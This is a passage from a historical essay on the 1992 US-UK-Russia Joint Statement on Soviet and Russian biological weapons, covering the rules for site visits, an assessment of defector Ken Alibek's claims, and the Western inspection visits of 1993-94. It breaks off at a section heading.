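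The evidence for this is thin. Kelly calls Alibek "a second defector" elsewhere in the same chapter, which would mean that no one defected between Pasechnik and Alibek, unless Kelly was counting only senior defectors. Leitenberg's plural could refer to several people, or he could be including Alibek and simplifying the order of events.

In January 1993, four days after Urban's interview with Pasechnik appeared, the Labour MP Paul Flynn asked the British government to publish the letter that the British and American foreign ministers had sent Yeltsin about the program. According to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, the minister Douglas Hogg replied that the exchanges of the previous two years had been confidential and that the government had no plans to publish them. The refusal may have protected the source, but it also means that outsiders cannot judge how good the new information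 was.

In response to the démarche, Yeltsin ordered an investigation of the St. Petersburg institute, and within three weeks senior officials from the three countries were meeting in Moscow. This was the second time a protest based on a defector's account had prompted Moscow to do more than general suspicion had.

### What Russia claimed in September

The talks took place on 10 and 11 September. Frank Wisner led the American delegation, Paul Lever the British, and Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov the Russian. The State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) contains the resulting text, which the department released on 14 September.

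The first part is a list of steps that Russia "stated that it had taken". Apart from the decree, the declaration to the UN and the investigation in St. Petersburg, the main ones were these:

- It had ended offensive research, dismantled "experimental technological lines" for producing agents and closed the weapons testing facility.
- It had cut the staff of the military's biological programs by 50 percent and their research funding by 30 percent.
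- It had replaced the Defense Ministry department that ran the offensive program.

The wording attributes all of this to the Russian government, and the Americans and British did not endorse it. Dybvik quotes a senior American official as saying "we do not accept all that's been claimed", though the official added that there was evidence of some dismantling.

Several of the claims were impossible to check as written. The cuts were given without a starting figure, and estimates of the workforce varied so widely that the size of a 50 percent cut was unclear. The cuts applied to the military programs, so they gave no indication of staffing at Biopreparat. The claim about dismantling covered experimental production lines but did not address the reserve plants.

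The Joint Statement has larger omissions. It does not mention stockpiles, the bombs and warheads in Kuntsevich's report, or Biopreparat, which had been the Americans' main complaint a few weeks earlier. The Russians were apparently more forthcoming in the talks. The American official said that they had admitted what they were doing and where, and that there had been "cover-ups". But the text included none of these admissions, so nobody could later hold the Russian government to them.

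### What Russia agreed to do

In the second part, Russia agreed to accept visits to its non-military biological sites, provide information on request about what it had dismantled, clarify its answers on Form F, and invite prominent independent scientists to help investigate questions of compliance.

In the third part the three governments agreed to set up working groups and gave nine subjects for them to discuss. Kelly counts six groups, and the two numbers agree if the first four subjects went to one group:

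- visits to military sites, measures to monitor compliance and ways of testing them, and an examination of facilities for equipment or capacity that did not fit their stated purpose
- cooperation on biological defense
- the conversion of weapons facilities to civilian use
- a confidential exchange of information about past offensive programs
- regular reports to legislatures and the public on biological research
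- long-term exchanges of scientists

The examination of equipment and capacity was potentially the most useful of these. It addressed a problem from the 1991 visits, when the visitors could see that a fermenter was too big for vaccines but had no agreed standard to measure it against. Some of the other subjects were included for Russia's benefit, since it needed foreign money to convert its plants and employ its scientists. Kelly says the three governments carried out none of these ideas except the visits to non-military facilities.

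### Did Russia agree to open its military sites?

Leitenberg says that Russia committed itself in the Joint Statement to allow access to the Defense Ministry's biological weapons facilities. According to Kelly's summary, Russia accepted visits only to non-military sites. The statement's text supports Kelly on this point.

| | Non-military sites | Military sites |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Steps Russia agreed to take | Subjects for the working groups |
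| Timing | "At any time" | None given |
| Type of access | Unrestricted access, sampling, interviews, taping | The same |
| What the host may protect | Proprietary information | Confidential information |
| Return visits | After the first visits to Russia | Reciprocal |

Russia agreed to visits to "any non-military biological site at any time". For military sites, the three governments agreed only to negotiate, through working groups created "to address" visits. Leitenberg's reading is understandable, because the passage on military sites then describes the visits in detail, as if they were going to happen. Russia had at least accepted, for the first time, that such visits were a proper subject for talks.

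Kelly also misstates the first working group's subject as visits to non-military sites. In the Joint Statement, the subject is visits to military sites. The difference matters because Russia had already agreed to the non-military visits, leaving only the rules to settle, whereas the governments still had to agree on whether to allow any military visits.

American officials encouraged the more generous reading. One told reporters on 14 September that Russia had issued "a blanket invitation to visit facilities of concern", although the invitation did not cover Kirov, Zagorsk or Sverdlovsk.

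The Joint Statement distinguished between military and non-military sites, and Biopreparat's institutes were open to visitors because they were officially civilian. Russia's commitment therefore relied on the same civilian status that had served as Biopreparat's cover story. The statement did not define a military facility. Because army officers had managed Biopreparat and the Defense Ministry had been its customer, a strict definition might have closed its institutes to visitors too. Two years later, the definition was still on the three governments' agenda.

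### The legal status of the Joint Statement

The Joint Statement is commonly called the Trilateral Agreement, but it is best understood as a political commitment among governments already bound by the BWC, rather than as a treaty. It has no provisions for ratification, entry into force, duration or settling disputes, and the Americans published it as a statement by Boucher. Leitenberg writes that officials signed it, and the British government called it "a joint statement signed in September 1992" in Hansard (1994), but a signature alone would not make it legally binding.

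British ministers used different names for the Joint Statement. In April 1994 Hogg called it a "trilateral agreement", according to Hansard (1994). In November his colleague Nicholas Soames called it a "joint statement" and said that the three governments were holding discussions aimed at "establishing confidence" in Russian compliance. Soames's description is closer to the text and to the American official's 1992 remark that the statement was meant to "launch a process".

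### The rules for visits

The text sets out what visitors could do at a site but not how visits would be arranged. According to Kelly, the visits were to take place in rounds of four sites, in all three countries. The visiting side would give 24 hours' notice, which was meant to allow for travel within Russia and the United States. Kelly thought this amounted to no notice at all for the people at the site. It was far less than the months of warning the hosts had in 1991.

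The visitors also had to submit a written "expression of concern", both when they gave notice and when they arrived, setting out which features of the site they thought violated the treaty. This prevented either side from demanding a tour without giving a reason, and it gave the hosts a specific charge to answer. But it was risky for a government relying on defectors, because the hosts could learn from a precise concern what the visitors knew and perhaps who had told them. A vague concern revealed less but was easier to dismiss.

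Before the visits could begin in earnest, the three sides had to agree on how to protect commercial secrets. The Joint Statement had made the right to visit subject to proprietary information "on the basis of agreed principles", and in September 1992 nobody had agreed on any. The working group on visits finished these rules by 12 May 1993, eight months later. They required the hosts to do three things:

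- arrange a briefing by the facility's own representatives on its current work, products and research
- make sure that staff were present who had permission to discuss past activity
- provide information about hazards, safety and medical requirements

The first visits to Biopreparat probably explain some of this. If the hosts had to explain the safety rules and bring people who were allowed to talk, it would be harder for them to repeat the quarantine excuse used at Obolensk or the long telephone break taken at Koltsovo.

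The same rules limited audio and video recording and sampling, all of which the Joint Statement had allowed. They also introduced managed access, under which a host can restrict what visitors see, record or sample to protect secrets. A host might cover equipment or keep visitors out of a room, and try to answer their concern another way. Kelly thought this brought "significant limitations" to the investigations.

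There were good reasons for managed access. The Americans and British had agreed to return visits, and a drug company would not want competitors to learn how it made its products. But Kelly concluded that managed access works only if the host is highly cooperative, because visitors who are kept out of a room must decide whether to believe the host's explanation. If they trust the host, they may accept that the room holds a commercial process. After 1991 the Americans and British had little reason to trust Biopreparat, so each restriction made them more suspicious.

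### What the rules left open

The Joint Statement uses "site" and "facility" interchangeably and defines neither. Visitors were limited to four sites a round rather than free to go anywhere at any time, so the definition decided how much they could see. Several organizations could share one location, and if the building next door counted as a separate site, visitors would have to use another of their four visits to enter it.

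Kelly writes that the three governments also never settled whether the United States and Britain counted as one party or two. Four visits to Russia would entitle the Russians to four visits in the two countries combined if they were one party, and to eight if they were two. Kelly thought the scheme would have become lopsided either way, because Russia had so many more sites of legitimate concern.

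The two sides understood reciprocity differently from the start. Under the Joint Statement, "comparable visits" to American and British sites would follow the first visits to Russia. Yet on the day of its release, a senior American official said that Russian visits to civilian facilities in the United States depended on "a positive outcome" of those first visits, a condition that does not appear in the document. It would have let Washington refuse the return visits if it disliked what its team found in Russia, when Moscow would most want them.

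The Joint Statement had no provision for a host refusing a visit or restricting it so heavily that it was useless. It gave nobody the job of deciding whether a visit had "removed ambiguities", and it set no deadline for the working groups. A dissatisfied government could go back to the consultations and Security Council complaints available under the BWC, but Russia had inherited the Soviet veto on the Council.

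Any penalty therefore had to come from outside the document. The American official said in September that the Russians understood their conduct would affect other agreements, including the START nuclear treaty and the new chemical weapons convention. But the United States also wanted those agreements, and it wanted Yeltsin to stay in power, so it could not easily threaten to abandon them. In the late 1990s Baker told Frontline that there was "no excuse" for Russia to keep suspect military sites closed while taking Western money, and that Washington was in a position to push very hard.

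## What Ken Alibek revealed and what has held up

In October 1992, a month after the three governments issued the Joint Statement, Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, flew to the United States with his wife and children. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 until early that year, and had earlier run the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Pasechnik had seen the program from one research institute, while Alibek had helped run the whole organization from its Moscow headquarters. Later evidence supports most of what Alibek said about Biopreparat itself. His claims about intercontinental missiles have held up poorly, as have some of his statements after he became a public figure.

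### An officer in civilian clothes

Alibek, a Kazakh born in 1950, studied military medicine in the Siberian city of Tomsk and joined Biopreparat in 1975. He worked at the reserve plants in Omutninsk and Berdsk, and in 1983, at 32, he took command at Stepnogorsk with orders to develop a new anthrax weapon. He moved to headquarters in 1987. By 1988 he was an army colonel, but he never wore his uniform. According to Alibek and Handelman, he carried two internal passports, one giving his military rank and the other identifying him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat.

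Alibek said he had tried to stop the weapons work from inside. In his telling, he drafted a decree in 1990 to end it at Biopreparat, and Gorbachev approved it, but somebody had slipped in a paragraph ordering the organization to stay ready to resume production. In his memoir he credits Gorbachev's decree with the destruction of the weapons assembly lines at Stepnogorsk, Omutninsk and three other plants. If the story is right, Gorbachev approved an order that made sense only if Biopreparat had weapons work to end. But the account depends largely on Alibek's word, and it shows him in a good light.

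Alibek resigned from the army and from Biopreparat in January 1992, within weeks of his tour of the American sites. *Atoning for Advancing Terror*, a Boston Globe profile (Abel, 2001), reports that he fled after deciding that politicians were lying to him and that the United States was not making biological weapons. In NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors*, a 2001 conversation with one of his debriefers, Alibek said that when the two men first met, he was still "not absolutely sure" that the Americans had stopped. In his memoir, he was already convinced by the time he saw Pine Bluff, about a year before that meeting. The trip probably did shake his belief, but the memoir makes the change look more complete than it was.

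Abel reports that the CIA helped Alibek defect. Alibek says that he and his family returned to Moscow from a vacation in Kazakhstan and spent part of the night in their apartment so that the KGB would think the vacation was over. They left for the international airport before dawn.

### A year of questions

Nearly every weekday morning for a year, Alibek drove to an office building in a small Virginia city to answer questions from intelligence agencies, the State, Defense and Agriculture departments, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Alibek and Handelman, the officials mostly wanted to know how much of the stockpile and production capacity Russia had shut down. He was frustrated that few asked what the weapons could do. One defense analyst told him, "We're only interested in what you know, not what you think could happen."

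This was a sensible way to question a defector. Alibek had run laboratories and plants but had never planned a war, and many of his claims that later drew criticism were about what he thought could happen.

Alibek felt that nobody understood him until Bill Patrick arrived, two months after the first session. Patrick had supervised the development of biological weapons at Fort Detrick before the United States gave them up, so he could judge whether Alibek's technical answers made sense. Patrick put his head down on the table when Alibek told him how much the Soviet plants could produce.

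Patrick's reaction suggests an expert found the figures believable, but it doesn't confirm them. He also told NOVA that the Americans had known "absolutely nothing" about the Soviet program. The CIA had been studying Pasechnik's account for three years by then, so either nobody had told him or he was exaggerating.

Alibek could tell the Americans three things that Pasechnik could not. He knew how the institutes, reserve plants and headquarters fitted together, and he knew what the plants could produce because he had run one of them. He could also explain what had happened behind the scenes during the 1991 visits, since he had organized much of the deception himself. His account of the deception was an admission against his own interest, and the visitors' accounts support it.

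It also meant that Alibek had been lying to the same governments less than two years earlier, often to officials in person. The Americans had to decide whether he was now telling the truth.

### Five years of silence, then a memoir

The United States did not announce Alibek's defection. He believed that this was at Moscow's request. Reports of an unnamed second defector appeared in 1993 and 1994, but the public did not learn who he was until early 1998, when he gave an interview to the New York Times. CBS News' *Defector* summarized his main claims from that interview: the Soviet Union had possessed hundreds of tons of anthrax and smaller amounts of smallpox and plague for use on missiles, and some of the program still existed in Russia. (CBS called plague a virus. It is a bacterium, and not every error in the coverage of Alibek was his.)

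Later that year he gave a long interview to Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on chemical and biological weapons. The published interview, *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union* (Tucker, 1999), covered the program's size, delivery methods and military thinking, as well as the Sverdlovsk accident. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, came out the same year. The New York Review of Books repeated his warning that the 12 million doses of smallpox vaccine then stored in the United States would not stop an epidemic.

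The publicity had consequences in Russia. A former colleague visiting Washington in 1998 warned Alibek that Yuri Kalinin, still the head of Biopreparat, was telling people Alibek would never leave Moscow alive if he went back. Alibek had also heard from friends that the KGB had interrogated nearly everyone he had worked with, and that some had suffered for knowing him.

### The size of Biopreparat

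Alibek's general picture of a very large organization is well confirmed by the 1992 article in *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, the 1991 visits and Leitenberg's count of facilities. His figure of about forty sites for Biopreparat alone is higher than the two dozen in the newspaper, perhaps because he included plants that belonged to other ministries but worked for Biopreparat.

His staff figures are less reliable. *Bioweapons from Russia*, Tucker's spring 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, cites his estimate that the entire program employed 70,000 people, including some 40,000 at Biopreparat, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. That October, Alibek told two congressional subcommittees that he had been responsible for approximately 32,000 employees (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). Both accounts put more than half of the program's staff in Biopreparat, but their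 figures for Biopreparat differ by 8,000 people, and both are above the newspaper's 25,000. Many of the higher totals in later books and articles probably come from Alibek, so they are weak evidence that he was right.

The number of agents turned into weapons is a better test. Tucker, relying on defectors, writes that Soviet scientists studied about 50 disease agents and turned about a dozen into weapons. Lev Zaikov's secret letter to Gorbachev, which neither defector could have seen before giving his account, put the number of "recipes" at 12 by 1985. Leitenberg counts 13 tested agents by 1990.

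These numbers are harder to reconcile with a remark in the memoir that Biopreparat was developing a new weapon every year in the late 1980s. At that rate, the total should have risen by about five between 1985 and 1990. Alibek may have been counting new versions of old weapons, or repeating what the plan called for.

### What Stepnogorsk could make

The Stepnogorsk plant officially made pesticides and fertilizer. Alibek told NOVA that when he finished his work there in 1986, the plant could make at most 300 tons of anthrax in 250 days, which disappointed him because he had hoped for 1,000. Patrick replied that this single plant could outproduce the old American program by 300 to 1. The Soviet Union had three other anthrax plants, at Kurgan, Penza and Sverdlovsk.

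Alibek's account of the plant in Kazakhstan is the best confirmed of his major claims, largely because Kazakhstan's new government owned the plant after 1991 and had no reason to protect the old cover story. Western visitors saw the production buildings and their 20,000-liter fermenters. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) found that the Kazakh sites had played a key role in the Soviet program, from research to production and testing. In 1998 Kazakhstan agreed to dismantle the plant in return for American money.

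The visitors could confirm the plant's purpose and enormous scale, but not the figure of 300 tons, which was an estimate of what the plant could make in a war. Nobody ever ran it at that rate for 250 days. Other published figures are far lower. Tucker's article says that in 1987 the entire complex could have made 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague a week, while Alibek's figure for one plant works out at more than eight tons a week. The smaller figure covers only dried material and the larger may not, but that is unlikely to explain why one is about forty times the other. It is safer to say that Stepnogorsk could have made far more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required.

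### Smallpox

Alibek said that the Soviet program had developed the smallpox virus as a weapon and that the military had stored it by the ton. These two claims need to be considered separately.

The first claim is well supported. Technicians at Koltsovo admitted to smallpox research during the 1991 visit. Stronger evidence appeared ten years later, when Pyotr Burgasov, a former senior Soviet health official, told an interviewer about a test near Vozrozhdeniye Island. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), he said airborne smallpox had infected a young technician collecting plankton from a ship. She fell ill after returning home to Aralsk and infected her brother and others. Alibek reported the interview to a congressional committee that December, but it attracted no attention.

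An official Soviet report on the outbreak then came to light, and *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes a translation. The report confirmed that an outbreak unknown in the West had occurred in 1971. The link to a weapons test comes from Burgasov, who was not always honest and had defended the tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk abroad in the 1980s. But this time he was contradicting the official line and had nothing obvious to gain. He was also independent of Alibek, who was still in school or university at the time of the outbreak.

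Alibek's rank gave him good reason to know roughly what the Soviet military held, but no document or second witness has publicly confirmed the tonnage he claimed. Alibek and Handelman write of "dozens of tons of plague and smallpox" stored near Moscow and other cities. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said that the Ministry of Defense kept the weapons at its own facilities, and he mentioned Kirov. No Western team has ever inspected those sites, and Alibek says Russia has since destroyed the stocks.

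### Missile warheads

The first chapter of *Biohazard* describes how a general of the 15th Directorate called Alibek to army headquarters early in 1988 to meet three colonels from the General Staff. The general told him that the leadership had decided to arm SS-18s, the largest Soviet intercontinental missiles, with biological weapons. Alibek worked out that his plants would need up to two weeks to supply enough anthrax, which satisfied the colonels. In later meetings he heard New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago named as targets.

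Leitenberg disputes that such a weapon existed. He and Raymond Zilinskas found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. The delivery systems they could document were spray tanks for medium bombers and bombs that released many bomblets, and neither could reach the continental United States except Alaska. The likely targets were therefore Europe and China. This contradicts Alibek's statement that the stockpile was meant for use against the United States and its allies.

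Alibek may have described the 1988 meeting accurately and still misled his readers about what came of it. He describes hearing about a decision and making some calculations, but not seeing a finished warhead. He also writes that nobody had previously considered using the SS-18 to carry biological weapons, but work on a biological version apparently began in the 1970s, stalled, and never produced a weapon. The SS-18 reportedly did not come up in his debriefings, and American intelligence agencies do not believe that the biological version existed.

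One piece of evidence on the other side is Anatoly Kuntsevich's 1992 report to Yeltsin, which mentioned rocket warheads. The press account of the report gave no ranges, so Kuntsevich could have meant short-range rockets or unfinished designs.

Alibek's memoir shows why he was a weak witness on deployment. He writes that he had never before met anyone from the colonels' unit, and that Biopreparat "paid little attention to the details of deployment".

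### Engineered agents

Alibek said Soviet scientists had used genetic engineering to make diseases harder to treat or vaccinate against. Other evidence confirms that they did this research. In 1997 scientists at Obolensk published a paper in the British journal *Vaccine* about an altered strain of anthrax that could overcome a vaccine. Alibek says the work began as a weapons project in the 1980s. But according to Leitenberg, the Soviet stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of ordinary strains. Some of the newer agents had apparently passed their tests by then, so the program may have been close to adopting them.

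Alibek's most disputed claim is about a weapon that would combine smallpox with another virus, such as Ebola. In 1989 he approved and funded a secret project of this kind at Koltsovo. From 1994 on, he found papers in which the same team reported adding foreign genes to vaccinia, the mild relative of smallpox used as a vaccine. The scientists described this as medical research, but Alibek was certain that they were following the original plan, using vaccinia as a substitute for smallpox.

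Peter Jahrling, a scientist at the army's medical research institute who had attended some of the early debriefings, called the combined weapon "sheer fantasy". Others asked why anyone would want it, since each disease was deadly enough alone. Alibek replied that weapons designers have never stopped at what was good enough, and gave the machine gun and the hydrogen bomb as examples. This reasonably explains the motive, but it doesn't show that the weapon would have worked.

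Alibek and Handelman are more careful about the combined agent than their book's reputation suggests. Alibek writes that he has "no way of knowing" whether anyone created it. He knew firsthand that the project existed, but he inferred what became of it from published papers. His debriefers told him that he could not deduce intentions from the nature of the research.

### Russia after 1992

Alibek wrote in 1999 that a large part of the offensive program "remains viable". He accepted that the stockpiles were gone and that offensive work had ended at the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of Health and Agriculture. He mainly suspected the military sites. The commanders of all three main military institutes had become generals between 1992 and 1994, and foreigners still could not visit the institutes. Kalinin also kept his military rank five years past the normal retirement age, which was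 odd for the head of a civilian drug company. In 1997 the general in charge of the Sverdlovsk compound told its internal newspaper that "we are restoring what was destroyed between 1986 and 1989."

The general's remark is the most suspicious of these, but Alibek got it from a Russian investigative magazine, and it could refer to laboratories for defensive work. Alibek had no inside knowledge of any of this, because he had left Biopreparat in January 1992 and followed later events as an informed reader of the Russian press.

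Alibek's prediction has held up poorly for Biopreparat. Leitenberg writes that Western aid programs eventually gave foreigners access to Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture facilities, and assurance that the facilities were doing legitimate civilian work. The prediction is uncorroborated for the military institutes, which remain closed. *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, a critical 2007 Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Alibek himself had reversed his position on Russian work by 2005.

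Alibek also wrote that knowledge from the Soviet laboratories had spread to hostile governments and terrorist groups. The concern about governments had some basis. Tucker's article reports that Iran offered former weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, and that Russian scientists knew of at least five colleagues who had gone there. But Leitenberg concluded that virtually no proliferation took place.

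### Publicity, contracts and credibility

By the time of the anthrax letters in autumn 2001, Alibek was president of Advanced Biosystems, a Virginia company that had received several million dollars in government contracts. It was researching ways to strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once. He was also asking Congress for a central agency on biological warfare and a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Los Angeles Times later counted about $28 million in contracts and grants linked to his work. In 2007 he was raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine and hoped to sell its products to the American emergency stockpile.

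He therefore stood to gain if the government took the threat more seriously, and some of his public statements went well beyond anything he had seen. He told the Los Angeles Times that an attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq he said there was no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but searchers later found no biological weapons there. Philip Russell, a retired army general and physician, told the newspaper that he had come to find Alibek "more fanciful than precise".

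Alibek's account of the Battle of Stalingrad supports Russell's criticism. He told Congress in 1998 that an outbreak of tularemia among German troops in 1942 was very likely caused by a Soviet biological attack. He based this on a paper he had written as a cadet from published medical sources. German wartime records weaken his claim. The disease was common in the region and had caused large outbreaks there since 1926. The epidemics began in winter, while he placed the outbreak in late summer. Soviet civilians caught it before the Germans did, and the German field forces recorded only 1,771 cases between 1939 and 1943.

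Scientists also doubted his medical ideas. John Mekalanos of Harvard Medical School told Abel that he knew of no way to adjust the immune system as Alibek proposed. Jeanne Guillemin, who had worked on the Sverdlovsk study, called the idea appealing but impractical. In 2003 Alibek and a colleague announced that smallpox vaccination might increase resistance to HIV. Two leading medical journals rejected their paper, but another journal published a version in 2010. These disputes raise questions about his scientific judgment but have little bearing on whether he was right about a factory he had commanded.

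Amy Smithson, who directed a project on chemical and biological weapons at the Stimson Center in Washington, defended Alibek to Abel. She said that some people resented him because they questioned his credentials, but that many others in and out of government thought his approach made good sense. Alibek said he wanted to raise awareness of the danger, and in *Biohazard* he presented his defensive research as a way to make amends for the weapons he had built.

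A stronger defense of Alibek's core testimony is that he gave it in private in 1992 and 1993, years before the book, the company and most of the contracts. He had other reasons to please his questioners then, since he needed a safe home for his family, but he did not yet have a business to promote. Anything he said for the first time after 1998 deserves more caution. The records of his debriefings are not public, so outsiders usually can't tell which claims he made then and which he added later.

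### How independent were the two defectors?

| | Pasechnik | Alibek |
|---|---|---|
| Last post | Director of a research institute in Leningrad | First deputy chief of Biopreparat in Moscow |
| Left | October 1989 | October 1992 |
| First questioned by | Britain | United States |
| Knew best | His own institute and the research at the others | The whole organization, production at Stepnogorsk, the deception of 1991 |
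| Knew little about | Production and military plans | Military plans and anything after early 1992 |
| Went public | January 1993 | Early 1998 |
| Later work | Government laboratory, then a drug company | Biodefense contractors and his own companies |

The two men left three years apart and first told their stories to different governments. There is no sign that they agreed on what to say. In separate firsthand accounts, both said that Biopreparat was a weapons organization and described the work of the same institutes.

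But Alibek already knew something about what Pasechnik had told the West. After Pasechnik fled, Biopreparat's headquarters had to work out what he could reveal. In January 1991 Alibek watched the Western team follow up Pasechnik's information, and could tell from their questions what they already believed. His American debriefers also knew Pasechnik's account, and may have revealed parts of it in their questions. Alibek therefore had a good idea of what they expected to hear, and could have shaped his account to match.

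Alibek and Pasechnik had worked in the same organization and heard the same briefings. Neither had served in the military institutes, so their agreement about the army's intentions could reflect what people inside Biopreparat believed. Alibek's most valuable evidence was about things that Pasechnik had not known and that others could check, and Stepnogorsk is the clearest example.

Other insiders filled some of the gaps. Sergei Popov, a former department chief who had used genetic engineering to develop weapons, had the laboratory experience that Alibek, as an administrator, often lacked. But by 2001 Popov was Alibek's friend and coworker in America, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it would have been from strangers. In the NOVA interview, for example, Alibek repeated a story Popov had told him the night before about how easily scientists could steal material from the Russian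 facilities.

Igor Domaradskij, who had worked at Obolensk, is a more independent witness. He stayed in Russia and published his memoir in 1995, four years before *Biohazard*. According to Issues in Science and Technology, he said that a scientist named Anisimov had developed an antibiotic-resistant strain of tularemia at the military institute in Sverdlovsk. In 1984 Anisimov took a sample to a new job at Biopreparat to use for his doctorate. Anisimov denied the theft, but tests found a marker unique to the Sverdlovsk strain, and senior officials covered the matter up. The story supports Alibek's claims about engineered agents and provides rare evidence of what the military side was making. Domaradskij also admitted that in March 1992, desperate for work, he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow but got no reply.

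## The visits of 1992 to 1994 and the collapse of the talks

Between October 1993 and March 1994, American and British teams visited four Russian sites under the Joint Statement, and Russian visitors went to three sites in the United States and one in Britain. The Western teams found strong signs of past weapons work, but they never got into a military institute. Talks about the rules for further visits continued until October 1995. The trilateral process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the Americans did not answer.

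Most of what outsiders know about these visits comes from David Kelly's chapter for VERTIC. Kelly was the only person who took part in all of them, on both sides, so he is the best witness available. But he was also a British official judging a process he had worked on for years, and the team reports needed to check his account were still secret when he wrote.

### The inquiry in St. Petersburg

The first event under the Joint Statement was a Russian inquiry that foreigners could observe. Yeltsin had ordered it after the démarche of August 1992, which accused the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, Pasechnik's old workplace, of continuing banned work. In 2013 slides for CISSM, his University of Maryland research center, Leitenberg credits "another defector" from that institute with prompting the September talks. This supports the view that the démarche's unnamed source was someone other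 than Pasechnik or Alibek.

A commission of senior Russian academics met from 18 to 21 November 1992 with the stated aim of determining whether any of the institute's activities violated the BWC. According to Kelly, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian commissioners looked on. Officials from Biopreparat and the ministries of Defense and Public Health also attended and played a passive role. The commission concluded that the institute was currently doing nothing untoward.

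The foreign observers were "deeply frustrated" by the superficial inquiry and by the work the institute was still doing. Kelly does not describe that work, so it is hard to say how serious the remaining problem was. The commissioners would also have had difficulty finding it. The British had been questioning people from the program for three years, and an academic from outside it could hardly have known as much about the institute as they did.

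### Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk

The first site visits came almost a year later. An American and British team went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. Pokrov had a veterinary virology institute under the Ministry of Agriculture. Berdsk and Omutninsk were chemical plants with reserve workshops for making weapons agents. Obolensk was the bacteriological institute that Western visitors had seen in 1991.

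In 1991 the visitors had seen only research institutes. By October 1993 Alibek, who had worked at both Omutninsk and Berdsk, had been answering American questions for about a year. Kelly says Alibek's information was very valuable and that satellite images and defectors' accounts helped considerably in planning the visits.

The rules called for 24 hours' notice, but the visitors often announced a Monday visit on the preceding Friday because travel in Russia was difficult. Kelly thought the Russian sites were clearly ready for them in any case. A team could have only 15 members, including interpreters and logistics staff, which was enough for a first look but not for a proper follow-up.

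At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams found four kinds of evidence that biological work had continued after the treaty came into force:

- large-scale production in hardened buildings
- chambers for testing airborne germs
- stricter biological containment than the current work required
- space for lines to fill weapons

The hardened buildings are probably the strongest evidence of these. A vaccine maker needs fermenters, but it has no obvious commercial reason to put them in a building that can withstand an attack. But a government could want its vaccine supply to survive a war, so even this was not proof. The equipment at Pokrov was more ambiguous. Leitenberg's slides for CISSM include photographs of fermenters and egg incubators there, and a lawful maker of animal vaccines could own both.

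The teams found room for filling lines but not the lines themselves, which would have been stronger evidence. The 1992 article in *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, as Leitenberg relays it, says that after Pasechnik's defection managers shipped the special equipment out of the reserve workshops, destroyed some of it and stored the rest elsewhere. They allegedly destroyed documents too. An empty hall could therefore mean that Russia had given up the capability or that the equipment was in storage, and the visitors had no way to find out which.

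The January visits took place just before a summit between Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton, and their main purpose, especially at Obolensk, was to look for signs of change. Kelly reports that workers had dismantled or destroyed certain facilities and equipment at Obolensk, and that Berdsk and Omutninsk had put some of theirs to different uses. He was unsure how much of this was due to the trilateral process. Obolensk was short of money, and he thought it had converted to legitimate work for economic reasons.

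### What the visitors concluded

American officials were much blunter in public. In April 1994 they told the *Washington Post* (quoted by Leitenberg) that the visits had revealed a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" that was still largely intact and linked to the military. One official added that an offensive program was still underway and that Yeltsin's decrees "have not filtered down to the working levels".

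The visits supported the first of these statements, since the teams had seen the buildings, but the claim that the program was still running depended largely on insiders. Leitenberg writes that two new defectors had supplied much of the information behind Western concerns, one in the winter of 1992 and the other in the fall of 1993.

The *Sunday Times* described the later defector's account in March 1994. He had reportedly told British intelligence that every facility opened to Western visitors had a convincing cover story about making vaccines, and that secret work continued in areas the visitors never saw. He also reported that a new secret facility was being built at Lakhta, near St. Petersburg. This defection differs from Alibek's in both date and country. Leitenberg quotes the newspaper without independent support for its claims, so they are best treated as one man's unconfirmed report.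 The defector could have known much about how institutes prepared for the visits of 1991, but if he left Russia that fall, he would have had little chance to learn what happened at Pokrov and Berdsk.

Kelly writes of "a considerable divergence of opinion" among Western officials over whether the Russian program was operational, dormant or no longer capable of mobilizing. He thought political interpretations based on other intelligence had colored the technical assessments of the sites. He considered this inevitable to some extent, because the Russians had not given a full account themselves.

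### Where one site ended and the next began

The Joint Statement had not defined "site", which caused trouble at three of the four places. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their locations with other organizations that worried the visitors. At Pokrov, the hosts denied that the institute had any relationship with an associated research institute.

The governments ended up defining a site legally, as whatever belonged to the organization named in the request, rather than as everything inside one fence or all the buildings that worked together. According to Kelly, the Russians would let the visitors into a neighboring facility only if the visitors gave up one of their other visits. The round allowed only four visits, so inspecting the neighboring facilities at Berdsk and Omutninsk would have required giving up two of them.

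Legal ownership was a poor way to identify the program's facilities, because the program had hidden its reserve workshops inside ordinary factories. If the 1993 defector was right that secret work took place in unvisited parts of the sites, the boundary dispute kept the teams out of the places they most needed to see.

The Russian hosts also had a legitimate grievance. The visiting teams wrote their reports after leaving Russia and sent them only to Washington and London. None of the three governments made any assessment during a visit. The Russians received a written statement of concern before each visit but apparently no formal findings afterward that they could accept or dispute, even though the process was meant to remove ambiguities.

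### The Russian visits to America and Britain

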